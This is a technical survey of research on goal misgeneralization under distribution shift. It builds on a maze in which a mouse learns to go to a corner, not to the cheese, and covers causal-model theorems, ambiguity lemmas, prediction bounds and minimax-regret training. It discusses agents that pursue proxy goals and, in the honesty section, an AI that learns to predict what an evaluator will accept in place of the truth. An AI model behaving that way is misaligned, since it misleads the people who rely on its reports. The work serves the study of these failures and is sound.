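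The remaining condition is that the decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the utility. Choosing a target meets this condition because it doesn't move the cheese, but most real actions violate it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result holds without this condition and shows how to apply it to agents that act repeatedly and see only part of their environment. In one example, an AI runs a sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, and the utility is higher when the grass is wet but lower when the sprinkler is used.

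The extension requires its own assumptions, which Ceriscioli and Mohan list in full in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. The observer must already know the direct effects of the agent's decision, and the utility must depend directly on that decision, as it does when running the sprinkler itself lowers utility. In the step-by-step maze, R depends on where the mouse is and not on the move it makes, so the designers would have to add something like a small penalty per step.

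The worked case uses the same switching point as the mouse example. The agent scores 1 if its decision matches a variable A, and the observer wants to know whether another variable, B, affects A. When B is set to 0, the agent switches at q = 5/7, which implies that A is 0 with probability 0.7. When B is set to 1, that probability is 0.1. The probabilities differ, so B is a cause of A.

### The theorems take the utility as given

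In all these calculations, the observer knew the agent's goal. Friedl and colleagues point out that Richens and Everitt's results assume a given, fixed utility, whereas an agent may have learned a goal that matches the training objective only during training.

Suppose the mouse values cheese in the corner half as much as cheese in the other place. With the sensor disabled, it now switches at q = 0.673. An observer who assumes that the mouse values all cheese equally will mistake this preference for a belief and conclude that the cheese is in the corner in 74% of levels, when the true figure is still 99%.

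The observer can catch this particular mistake by placing the cheese directly, in the corner with probability q and in the other place otherwise. The mouse then switches at two-thirds when it should switch at one-half. But this requires levels with the cheese away from the corner, which training may have lacked. The theorem assumes that someone knows the agent's policy under every shift, and that knowledge already includes the behaviour outside training that designers would like to predict.

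A robust agent's causal model doesn't favour the intended goal either. A mouse that wanted to avoid the hidden cheese would need the same probabilities as one that wanted to find it, and would switch at the same values of q, but in the opposite direction. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to compute good policies for any utility that depends on the model's variables. They suggest this may explain how narrow training produces general competence, but an agent with a wrong goal can have the same competence. A mouse that pursues the corner can be robustly capable with respect to R′ without knowing anything about the cheese, because the cheese isn't upstream of R′.

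### Ambiguity, divergence and a lemma

Friedl and colleagues treat the goal as the unknown. They separate the chance variables of the training environment from the objective that the developers reward, and write S for the set of distributions available in training. Their definitions are as follows, where R is the objective and R′ is some other utility.

1. Training is ambiguous between R and R′ if, on every distribution in S, the two utilities have the same set of optimal policies.

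2. R′ substantially diverges from R if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for R′ does far worse on R than the best policy for R.

3. An agent misgeneralizes its goal on new distributions if it is optimal for R on all of S, and on the new distributions it is optimal for some R′ but far from optimal for R.

Their lemma applies when training may output any agent that is optimal for R on S. If such training is ambiguous between R and a substantially divergent R′, it may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

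The proof uses an agent that is optimal for R′ on every distribution. This agent is also optimal for R on S because of the ambiguity, so training may output it. The divergence implies that it does badly by R on some distribution outside S while remaining optimal for R′.

To apply this to the visible maze, we assume that the level ends as soon as the mouse reaches the cheese or the corner. Otherwise a mouse could fetch the cheese on its way to the corner and be optimal for both goals, and R′ would not substantially diverge from R. The table compares three versions of training. In all three, the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of levels after the shift.

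| | Cheese visible, never elsewhere in training | Cheese visible, elsewhere in 1% | Cheese hidden, elsewhere in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for R in training | Reach the corner | Reach the cheese in every level | Always choose the corner |
| Best for R′ in training | Reach the corner | Reach the corner in every level | Always choose the corner |
| Ambiguous | Yes | No | Yes |
| Best later return on R | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
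| Corner mouse's later return on R | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lemma applies | Yes | No | Yes |

If the cheese is in the corner in every training level, a policy that is optimal for reaching the cheese is also optimal for reaching the corner, however much the walls vary. Optimal behavior in training is therefore consistent with either goal. A mouse that pursues the corner meets the definition of goal misgeneralization after the shift.

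At a share of 0.01, the lemma no longer applies to the visible maze. The corner mouse earns 0.99 in training when 1.00 is possible, so it isn't optimal there. Under the definition, it therefore doesn't misgeneralize its goal, even though it behaves as before and still earns 0.10 later. One distinguishing level in a million would have the same effect. The definition is too strict to describe real training, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

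Allowing a little regret fixes this. An agent now counts as capable in training if its regret there is at most ε, and training counts as ambiguous if every policy that is optimal for R′ meets that standard. The proof needs almost no change, and with ε = 0.05 the corner mouse qualifies again. But the result now depends on how the developers group their levels, because the agent has to be capable on each distribution in S separately. If the levels with the cheese elsewhere form their own distribution, the corner mouse has a regret of 1 on that distribution and no longer qualifies, even though no levels have been added.

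Surprisingly, the strict definition applies in the hidden-cheese column at a share of 0.01 without any tolerance, because a cheese-seeking mouse still does best in training by always going to the corner. Distinguishing levels therefore remove the ambiguity only if the agent can recognize them well enough to act on the difference.

In the hidden cheese example, treating the agent as a map also lets the definition distinguish a mouse that pursues the corner from one that pursues the cheese with outdated odds, because a capable cheese-seeker changes its policy when it is told about the shift. Many trained networks can't be told. A network that receives only the current sensor reading follows the same policy before and after the shift, so the definition would count it as misgeneralizing even if it was pursuing the cheese all along.

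The definition also has the same weakness as Armstrong and colleagues' formula. R′ can be any utility, so the stuck mouse meets the definition when training has no distinguishing levels.

### Is training indifferent?

The lemma depends heavily on the premise that training may output any agent that is optimal on S. Under that premise, training may output the corner mouse, the stuck mouse, or a mouse that spins in circles after the shift. The proof shows that a competent agent with the wrong goal is always among the candidates, but not how likely training is to pick it.

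Friedl and colleagues define training as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Basing the definition on developers' knowledge is sensible because a training program with a fixed random seed outputs only one agent, which might well have the intended goal. Their example of training that isn't indifferent is a program that runs until the agent passes a capability threshold. It can separate a capable agent from an incapable one, but not the cheese mouse from the corner mouse, since both pass.

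Training is probably not indifferent between the intended goal and the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents kept going to the corner even when the training reward slightly favoured the cheese. An unbiased training method should have produced agents that followed the reward, so this one had an inductive bias towards the proxy. The lemma's "may" therefore seems to understate the risk of misgeneralization.

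With a leaning towards R, developers could get the intended goal from ambiguous training, perhaps every time, despite the lemma. But they would need grounds for expecting that leaning, and rewards on S can't provide any because both mice earn the same rewards there. The lemma therefore rules out a guarantee based on training feedback alone, but leaves open guarantees based on knowledge of the training method or on inspecting the network.

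The paper applies the lemma to honesty. Developers want an AI to report what it believes, even about things they can't check, but they can only reward answers that an evaluator judges correct. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A policy of giving the true answer then earns the same reward in training as a policy of giving the answer the evaluator would accept, but the two diverge later. If training doesn't favor some capable agents over others, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. For example, an AI that learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer's accurate labels might predict the engineer's verdict instead of the truth when the code has subtle faults.

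Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for cases where the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Under the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, every robustly capable agent then simulates the evaluator. This is a failure of the reward, however, because the feedback itself is wrong.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well an observer can predict what an agent will do after a shift from what it does in training. They assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. They also assume that this model is right about the effects of each decision in training, which they call grounding. The observer sees those effects too but can't see the model.

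The preference gap between decisions d and d* is the expected utility of d minus that of d* after the shift, according to the agent's model. Many models fit the training data, so the observer calculates the smallest gap across all of them. If that gap is above zero, the agent will not choose d*. If it is below zero for every pair of decisions, the observer can't rule out any decision.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The utility Y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and Z is a two-valued measure of blood pressure. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and neither Z nor Y fully reveals a patient's kind.

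| Kind of patient | Z | Y with treatment 0 | Y with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% who would have had Z = 1 anyway. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 works for half, so this group gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 when averaged over the whole population.

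Nobody has seen the other 60% of patients with Z = 1, so the AI's model could have treatment 0 work for all of them and treatment 1 for none. In that case, treatment 1's gap over treatment 0 is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, the smallest possible. If the model instead has treatment 1 work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, treatment 0's gap over treatment 1 is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8, again the smallest possible. Both smallest gaps are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment.

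The general formula for a shift that sets Z to z, when the agent has no other information about the case, is

smallest gap of d over d* = P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1,

where P_d is the probability in training under decision d. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, it gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

Bellot and colleagues show that these extremes are possible by writing out two complete models that match the training data perfectly. Under the second drug, the first model has treatment 1 succeeding in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%, while the second model has treatment 1 succeeding in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

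The observer can predict what the agent will do when the shift leads to conditions that were already common in training. With the same success rates among patients with Z = 1, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two-thirds of training patients had Z = 1. In the maze, the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training levels. If someone moves it away from the corner in every level, the smallest gap for going to the cheese over going to the corner is 0.01 + 0.01 − 1 = −0.98, barely above the lowest possible value of −1.

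That figure is so low because the bound allows hidden factors that affect both where the cheese is and whether reaching it is rewarded. An agent could believe that reaching cheese outside the corner is rewarded only in the unusual levels that put it there. If the observer can exclude such factors, the outcomes in the 1% apply to every level and the gap is 1. Bellot and colleagues likewise find tighter bounds when the observer knows something about where hidden common causes can be.

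Weaker information has the opposite effect. If the AI learns that blood pressure has shifted but not how, the bound falls to −1 regardless of the training data. If the AI's model can differ from the training probabilities by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance), the two smallest gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.

### When the agent's goal only approximates the given one

So far the observer has known that the agent maximizes Y. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has internalized a different utility, Y*, which the observer can't measure. Without an assumption about how Y* relates to Y, nothing constrains the agent's behaviour after a shift. They therefore assume that when Y = 1, Y* = 1 with probability at least α, for every decision and every value of Z.

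In the medical example, the smallest gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then at least

α · 0.4 − 1,

and the smallest gap in the other direction is at least α · 0.2 − 1. With α = 0.9 these come to −0.64 and −0.82. With α = 0 both are −1.

Most of the loss for treatment 1 arises because the assumption limits how often the AI can regard a good outcome as bad, but not how often it can regard a bad outcome as good. The known failures of treatment 0 therefore no longer count against that treatment. Raising α to 1 would improve the bound for treatment 1 only from −0.64 to −0.6, compared with −0.4 when the observer knows the utility. If the observer could also assume that Y* is 1 in at most 10% of cases where Y = 0, the bound would improve from −0.64 to −0.46.

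Bellot and colleagues stress that the observer doesn't need to know how Y and Y* relate after the shift, because the bounds allow for that uncertainty. Friedl and colleagues describe the same setting more narrowly, as covering only proxies that stay correlated with the real utility under shifts. The maze helps reconcile the two descriptions because it shows that the assumption, though it concerns training data, has to hold separately for each value of Z, including the value that the shift will make common.

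Let Y be the reward for reaching the cheese and Y* the reward for reaching the corner. For a mouse that goes to the cheese, Y* is 1 in 99% of the training levels where Y is 1. But in levels with the cheese outside the corner, Y* is never 1 when Y is, so α is 0 and the bound is −1. To get a better bound, the observer would have to find a goal that agrees with R in those levels too, and such a goal isn't the kind of proxy that causes goal misgeneralization. If training had no such levels, the observer has no data to estimate α for them.

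## Shift as a change in the mix of environments

Designers choose the mazes a mouse trains in, so they have more to work with than someone who can only watch the mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this fact to build a model of distribution shift specifically for goal misgeneralization. The model treats training and later use as two mixes of the same family of levels, such as mazes, and tracks the share of levels in each mix where the intended goal and the proxy goal conflict.

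### Distinguishing levels

Each level determines where the agent can start and how its actions change the state. The policy receives both the level and the state as input.

Given an intended goal R and a proxy goal R′, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R′ in that level is also optimal for R. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for R′ falls more than C short of the best return on R.

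The definitions concern only the reward lost by pursuing the proxy, because training can discourage the proxy only where there is such a loss. As a result, a few levels are classified unexpectedly. If walls cut off cheese that lies away from the corner, every policy earns 0 on R and is therefore optimal for R, so the level is non-distinguishing. If walls cut off the corner but not the cheese, every policy is optimal for R′, including one that avoids the cheese, so the level is distinguishing.

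A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for R′ does badly on it. A mouse that fetches the cheese on its way to the corner may be optimal for both goals, but another mouse could take a different route to the corner and miss the cheese. Friedl and colleagues' definition of divergence is stricter, since it requires every policy that is optimal for R′ to do badly.

In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift later raises the C-distinguishing share to β. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

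In our maze, α = 0.01 and β = 0.9. The corner policy loses the entire return of 1 in a distinguishing level, so any C below 1 works. Repainting the walls changes the mix of levels but not α, so the model separates this harmless shift from the harmful one.

### Training for average return

We have already applied the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues to noise on the cheese. It concerns training that accepts any policy within a margin ε of the best average return. For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the full statement is:

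If α ≤ ε, training accepts some policy that is optimal for R′ after the shift but whose return on R is then more than βC below the best achievable.

The proof builds this policy one level at a time, which is possible because the policy sees the level. In each distinguishing level, the policy follows one that is optimal for R′ but loses more than C on R. In every other level, it follows any policy that is optimal for R′, which by definition is also optimal for R. In training, it loses return only in a share α of levels, and at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α and stays within the margin. After the shift, it loses more than C in a share β of levels.

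With ε = 0.01, the corner policy just passes. Its shortfall after the shift is 0.90, which exceeds 0.9C for every C below 1.

Training slightly better doesn't remove the problem. At ε = 0.009 the corner policy fails, but a mouse that goes to the corner in nine out of ten distinguishing levels and to the cheese in the tenth loses 0.009 in training, so it passes. After the shift it earns 0.19.

The theorem requires the policy to be optimal for R′ after the shift. This excludes the stuck policy, so the theorem describes an agent that is still competent, which the models based on P(x, y) couldn't do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave inductive bias out of the theorem.

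### Training against the worst mix

The alternative is to train for low regret on the worst possible mix of levels. An adversary picks the mix where the current policy's average regret is highest, and training seeks the policy with the lowest regret against this adversary. This objective is called minimax expected regret. Since an average can't exceed its largest term, the adversary can do just as well by always picking the single worst level.

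The cheese policy has a worst-case regret of 0. The corner policy has a worst-case regret of 1 because the adversary can move the cheese away from the corner, even though such levels were rare in the original training mix.

The second theorem says that any policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on R after the shift. Its proof has three steps:

1. The later mix is one that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret on it is no higher than its worst-case regret.
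2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, because a policy that sees the level can act optimally in each one. The policy's regret on the later mix is therefore at most ε.
3. For the same reason, average regret on a mix equals the gap between the policy's average return and the best average return.

The proof doesn't use α, β or R′, so the theorem covers every change in the mix of levels and rules out both the stuck policy and the corner policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse: a policy within ε of the best return on every mix must be within ε of the lowest worst-case regret. Designers who want protection against all mixes therefore need such a policy, whatever method they use to find it.

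The adversary can be imperfect too. If it always finds a regret within η of the highest, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. An adversary that never moves the cheese finds a regret of 0 for the corner policy, when the highest is 1, so η is 1 and the guarantee is vacuous.

### When the mouse can't see the level

The second theorem needs a correction if the policy can't observe everything about the level. The example of the mouse with the smell sensor shows how large the correction is. The sensor is right 90% of the time, so a mouse that goes to the corner when the sensor fires and to the other place when it is silent has a regret of 0.10 wherever the cheese is. No rule based on the sensor has a lower worst-case regret.

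In the corrected theorem, the permitted shortfall is ε plus a gap, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret minus the lowest possible regret on the later mix. After the shift, the highest return any mouse can get is 0.90, so both terms are 0.10 and the gap is zero. Following the sensor is then optimal. On the original training mix, a mouse can get 0.99 by always going to the corner, so the gap is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The sensor-following mouse gives up exactly this much return there in exchange for protection against the worst case.

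The gap can be much worse. Suppose the family also contains levels where the mouse has no sensor and must guess between two places, so its worst-case regret can't go below 0.5. A mouse that can see the cheese in the other levels, but still goes to the corner on half of its visits, also has a worst-case regret of 0.5, so its policy is a minimax-regret policy. After the shift, it earns only 0.55 in the visible maze. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the corresponding training problem. Once the agent reaches the regret bound on all levels, the adversary picks only levels where regret can't fall further, and learning stalls. The paper proposes a refined objective to address this, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar refinement for partially observable environments.

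### Levels that nobody can solve

A simpler objective would be to maximize the worst-case return without considering regret. This works just as well if every maze level is solvable, but it fails if walls completely surround the cheese in some levels.

| Policy | Average return, training | Worst-case return, all levels solvable | Worst-case return, some unsolvable | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
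| Cheese | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stuck | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three policies earn 0 in a level where the cheese is unreachable, so worst-case return no longer distinguishes them. Regret is the best attainable return minus the policy's return. Both are 0 in an unsolvable level, so that level adds no regret.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) found in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary that minimizes the agent's return has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. They proposed an adversary that maximizes the agent's regret instead, and they connected these objectives to older rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Sampling environments uniformly corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, maximizing worst-case return to Wald's maximin rule, and minimizing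 worst-case regret to a rule proposed by Savage.

They also prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy does so and that the lowest return from a success exceeds the highest return from a failure by more than the spread of returns within either group. The condition on returns is easy to meet in a maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999 and at most 128 steps, so the slowest success earns about 0.88, the fastest earns close to 1, and a failure earns 0.

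The difference also shows up in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that minimizes return. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with cheese in the corner. The agents failed even in levels where the two goals agree, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

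### Distributionally robust optimization

Statisticians and operations researchers have a more general version of worst-case training. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey methods that choose a decision x to minimize

the largest expected loss of x over all distributions P in a set 𝒫.

The set 𝒫 is called the ambiguity set. It often contains every distribution within some radius of the training data, and the designer chooses the radius. A radius of zero gives ordinary average-case training, and a larger radius protects against larger shifts.

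The choice of distance determines which shifts the set can contain. With the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, moving from 1% to 90% distinguishing levels is a distance of

0.90 · ln(0.90/0.01) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.99) ≈ 3.82.

If only one training level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the distance is about 10. If none is, the distance is infinite and no radius would cover the shift in the maze, because a KL set contains no distribution that gives probability to levels the training distribution excludes.

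The Wasserstein distance avoids this limit. It measures the smallest average distance that probability must move between outcomes to turn one distribution into another. If moving the cheese by one square counts as a distance of 1, moving it ten squares in an extra 89% of levels gives a distance of 8.9. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that a Wasserstein set of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any outcome. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) adds that the distance uses the closeness of outcomes, whereas KL and related divergences use only their probabilities. The designers still have to decide which levels are close together, which in a maze means choosing how much distance to assign to moving the cheese.

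Unsolvable levels are also a problem for worst-case return in this model. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, so the shift in the maze has a size of 0.89. If every training level is solvable and 𝒫 contains all distributions within 0.89 of the training mix, the worst distribution for the cheese policy puts a probability of 0.89 on levels with unreachable cheese, which leaves a return of 0.11. The worst return for the corner policy is 0.10, so the two differ by 0.01, as they did in training. Over the same set, worst-case regret is 0 for the cheese policy and 0.90 for the corner policy.

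*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) makes the same comparison for prediction tasks. In its example, a learner predicts a coin flip with a number f between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The coin comes up 1 with an unknown probability between ½ and 1. A fair coin is the noisiest, so it has the highest unavoidable error and corresponds to the unsolvable maze. Minimizing worst-case error leads to f = ½, which has a regret of ¼ on a coin that always comes up 1. Minimizing worst-case regret leads to f = ¾, which has a regret of at most 1/16 on any of the possible coins.

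They also give an example that favours worst-case error. A learner can choose between three predictors and may face either of two conditions.

| Predictor | Error, condition 1 | Error, condition 2 | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

(Their third predictor has an error of slightly more than 0.5 in condition 1, and the table uses 0.51.) Minimax regret selects B, whose error is 0.01 lower than C's in condition 1 but 0.50 higher in condition 2. Minimizing worst-case error selects C, which seems the better choice. This can happen when agents have to act on partial information, but not in the fully visible maze, where one policy has zero regret everywhere.

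Agarwal and Zhang assume that every later distribution reweights the training data by a factor of at most B. For bounded losses, the error from using n samples is then proportional to B/√n. In the maze, B is 90, so with 10,000 levels this ratio is 0.9 before any constants, which is too large to give any protection. An adversary that can build its own levels can create rare ones directly.

### Three grid worlds

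Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added runs with no distinguishing levels and runs with only distinguishing levels. They then tested the trained agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

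They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomization samples levels from the fixed training mix.
- Prioritized level replay samples from the same mix but keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret, and trains on those.
- ACCEL does this too, and also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

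The two regret-based methods took about twice as long to run in the cheese mazes.

The thresholds given earlier, about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner maze and 1% in the dish maze, come from domain randomization. Keys and Chests also needed about 10%. CoinRun's figure is 2%, though nobody tested smaller positive shares there. To check that the agents' failures were failures of goals, the researchers also scored the agents on the proxies. The agents did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels their proxy scores rose as their scores on the intended goal fell.

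The regret-based methods usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the original mix. In the corner maze, all of these methods generalized correctly at α = 1%, where domain randomization still failed. ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest combination, and it was robust in all three environments at every positive α the researchers tried. They could compute exact regret because these mazes are small enough for a separate program to solve.

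Even so, the trained agents differed from those the second theorem describes. The researchers took one trained agent from each set-up and tested it with the cheese in 122 different squares of the same maze. Some methods left blind spots where the agent did badly, and a single blind spot is enough to make the worst-case regret high. Performance also fell as α fell, although the theorem's guarantee doesn't depend on α. The adversaries in these experiments could mostly only raise the frequency of levels that had already appeared.

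Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In the dish maze at α = 0.1%, agents trained this way gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since more training should shrink ε. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most regret-based runs achieved in 200 million.

The thresholds also depend on the agent's input, so no fixed share of distinguishing levels makes training safe. In the dish maze, the input encodes the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When both were encoded once, every method became fairly robust, even at small α.

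### When regret estimates fail

In one exception, ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomization in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate regret from experience, though it succeeded with exact regret. It estimated regret as the highest return ever earned in a level minus the agent's recent average return there. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return in one by luck. The estimated maximum in these levels therefore stayed too low, which made the estimated regret too low, and the adversary concentrated on the wrong levels.

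The same estimate can fail in our maze. Suppose a mouse has already learned to go straight to the corner, and the adversary tries a new level with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse has never reached this cheese, so its highest return and recent average return are both 0. The estimated regret is therefore 0, but the true regret is 1. The estimate would also be 0 if nobody could reach the cheese, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

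Dennis and colleagues use a second agent to estimate the best return, but this helps only if the second agent does better than the first. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in hard but feasible conditions both agents may fail at first, which again gives an estimate of zero. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the opposite error, where an adversary may overemphasize tasks on which the agent does badly because of randomness.

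Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route to the goal. Levels with a blocked route are rare among random mazes, and they are the hardest. The method estimates how much return the agent missed out on, using the agent's own predictions of future return. If the reward so far plus the predicted future return was 0.9 at some point, and the agent ended up with 0, it missed out on at least 0.9, assuming that the predictions are right and the environment has no randomness. This estimate identified hard levels better than earlier ones and led to better agents.

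It may work less well for misgeneralized goals. The CoinRun agent's critic made the same kind of prediction, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. If the cheese likewise made no difference to a mouse's critic, the mouse could walk past it without falling short of any predicted return. Mead and colleagues also score any level the agent has never solved as zero, because predictions can be too optimistic about unsolvable levels. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, this rule would discard the levels it needs, which are those with the cheese elsewhere.

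The best results therefore depend heavily on exact regret. Real tasks seldom come with a program that can solve them, and if they did, designers might have less need for a trained agent.

### Objections to the model

Sorting levels into distinguishing and non-distinguishing ones requires knowing the proxy goal, but only the analysis uses this classification. An adversary that maximizes regret uses only R. However, the designers of a real system couldn't calculate α, so they couldn't tell in advance whether ordinary training was safe.

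The distinguishing levels must also be available before deployment. The defence of this assumption is that designers can now train agents in a very wide range of situations, using simulators and learned models that generate environments. For cases where no such level is available, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. The theorem does not cover levels outside the family. For example, if no maze in the simulator has cheese outside the corner, the corner policy has a worst-case regret of 0.

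I find the third assumption, that the reward is right in distinguishing levels, the hardest to accept, because designers have usually thought least about the rarest levels. To train an agent on the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, for instance, somebody would first have to decide which object to reward. An adversary can make mistakes in the reward more harmful. If a bug gives a large reward for some odd behaviour in one level in a million, it will barely affect average-case training. Regret-based training will prioritise that level, because the agent appears to be missing a large return there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases, and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels.

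Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out a more general objection in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*: regret compares an agent with the best possible performance, so it can't separate a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They propose comparing the agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Suppose the best possible return is 1 and an agent earns 0, so its regret is 1. The agent has merely been useless if the return without it would also have been 0, but it has destroyed everything of value if that return would have been 1.

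To grade the harm, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world worth slightly less than the no-agent value, whereas a catastrophe lowers its worth much of the way to the second reference point.

This objection matters more for comparing failures than for the second theorem. If some policy does at least as well as having no agent, a policy with a regret of at most 0.01 does at most 0.01 worse than having no agent. But agents trained in practice have had blind spots, and we can't tell from their regret which blind spots are dangerous.

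### The level as a root variable

A change in the mix of levels is also an intervention in a causal model. The mechanisms are:

- level := a draw from the level distribution
- first state := start(level)
- move := policy(level, state)
- next state := movement(level, state, move)
- R and R′ := functions of the state, the move and the next state

The level is a root variable, meaning that nothing else in the model causes it. Replacing its distribution is a soft intervention on one mechanism and leaves the downstream mechanisms unchanged. The advantage of this approach is that it works with any program that generates levels, because nobody has to divide the maze into variables first.

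This convenience hides the differences between changes. Moving the cheese, rebuilding the walls and making the floor slippery are now all interventions on "level". The hypothesis that few mechanisms change at a time becomes trivial, since only one can change. The rule that usually puts the cheese in the corner becomes part of the level generator, so the graph no longer shows that this rule produces the correlation between R and R′.

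A change in the mix of levels cannot represent every kind of shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates shifts in the starting state, the dynamics, the reward, the observations and how the policy runs. In its grid world, for example, the agent may start from a different side, the obstacles may begin to move, or the agent's view may shift by one cell. A level can include the first two changes, but the shifted view does not fit naturally because the policy receives the level and the state directly, not through a camera. A modeller could store the camera's settings in the level and allow only policies that respond to the picture, but then only the weaker theorem for partly hidden levels would apply. Changes in the reward or in the agent's own abilities remain outside the model.

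ACCEL's edits restore some of the lost structure. Adding a wall or moving the cheese changes one part of a level and leaves the rest unchanged, much like an intervention on a single variable. In further experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that put the cheese on a random square. ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization even when the original training mix contained no such levels. The designers had to include the cheese's position among the things that can change, though they didn't have to identify the corner as a proxy.

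## Shifts that come from the agent's behaviour and capabilities

Each shift so far has come from outside the mouse. A mouse can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own behaviour. If it learns to squeeze through gaps, for example, it may find new ways to pursue the same goal in an unaltered maze.

### The states a policy visits

Suppose a narrow gap joins two rooms, A and B. At each step, a mouse in room A gets through the gap with probability 0.01, and a mouse in room B comes back with probability 0.5. In the long run, the mouse spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, of its time in room B. Once it learns to get through from room A with probability 0.5, it spends half its time in room B. If the best moves for the intended goal and the proxy are the same in room A but different in room B, this learning raises the share of time in which the two conflict from about 2% to 50%.

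The share of time a policy spends in each state is its state-visitation distribution. Let P_π(s, s′) be the probability that policy π leads from state s to state s′ in one step. The long-run shares φ_π then satisfy

φ_π(s′) = the sum over s of φ_π(s) · P_π(s, s′).

If R depends only on the state, the policy's average reward per step is the sum over s of φ_π(s) · R(s). The average for R′ uses the same weights φ_π(s), so the gap between the two averages is a weighted sum of the differences R′(s) − R(s). A change in the policy can change the weights. That change is still a covariate shift, since the best move in each state stays the same, but the formula connects the shift to the policy that caused it.

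### Predictions that change their own data

Predictors can cause shifts too. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe such cases with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

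PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ).

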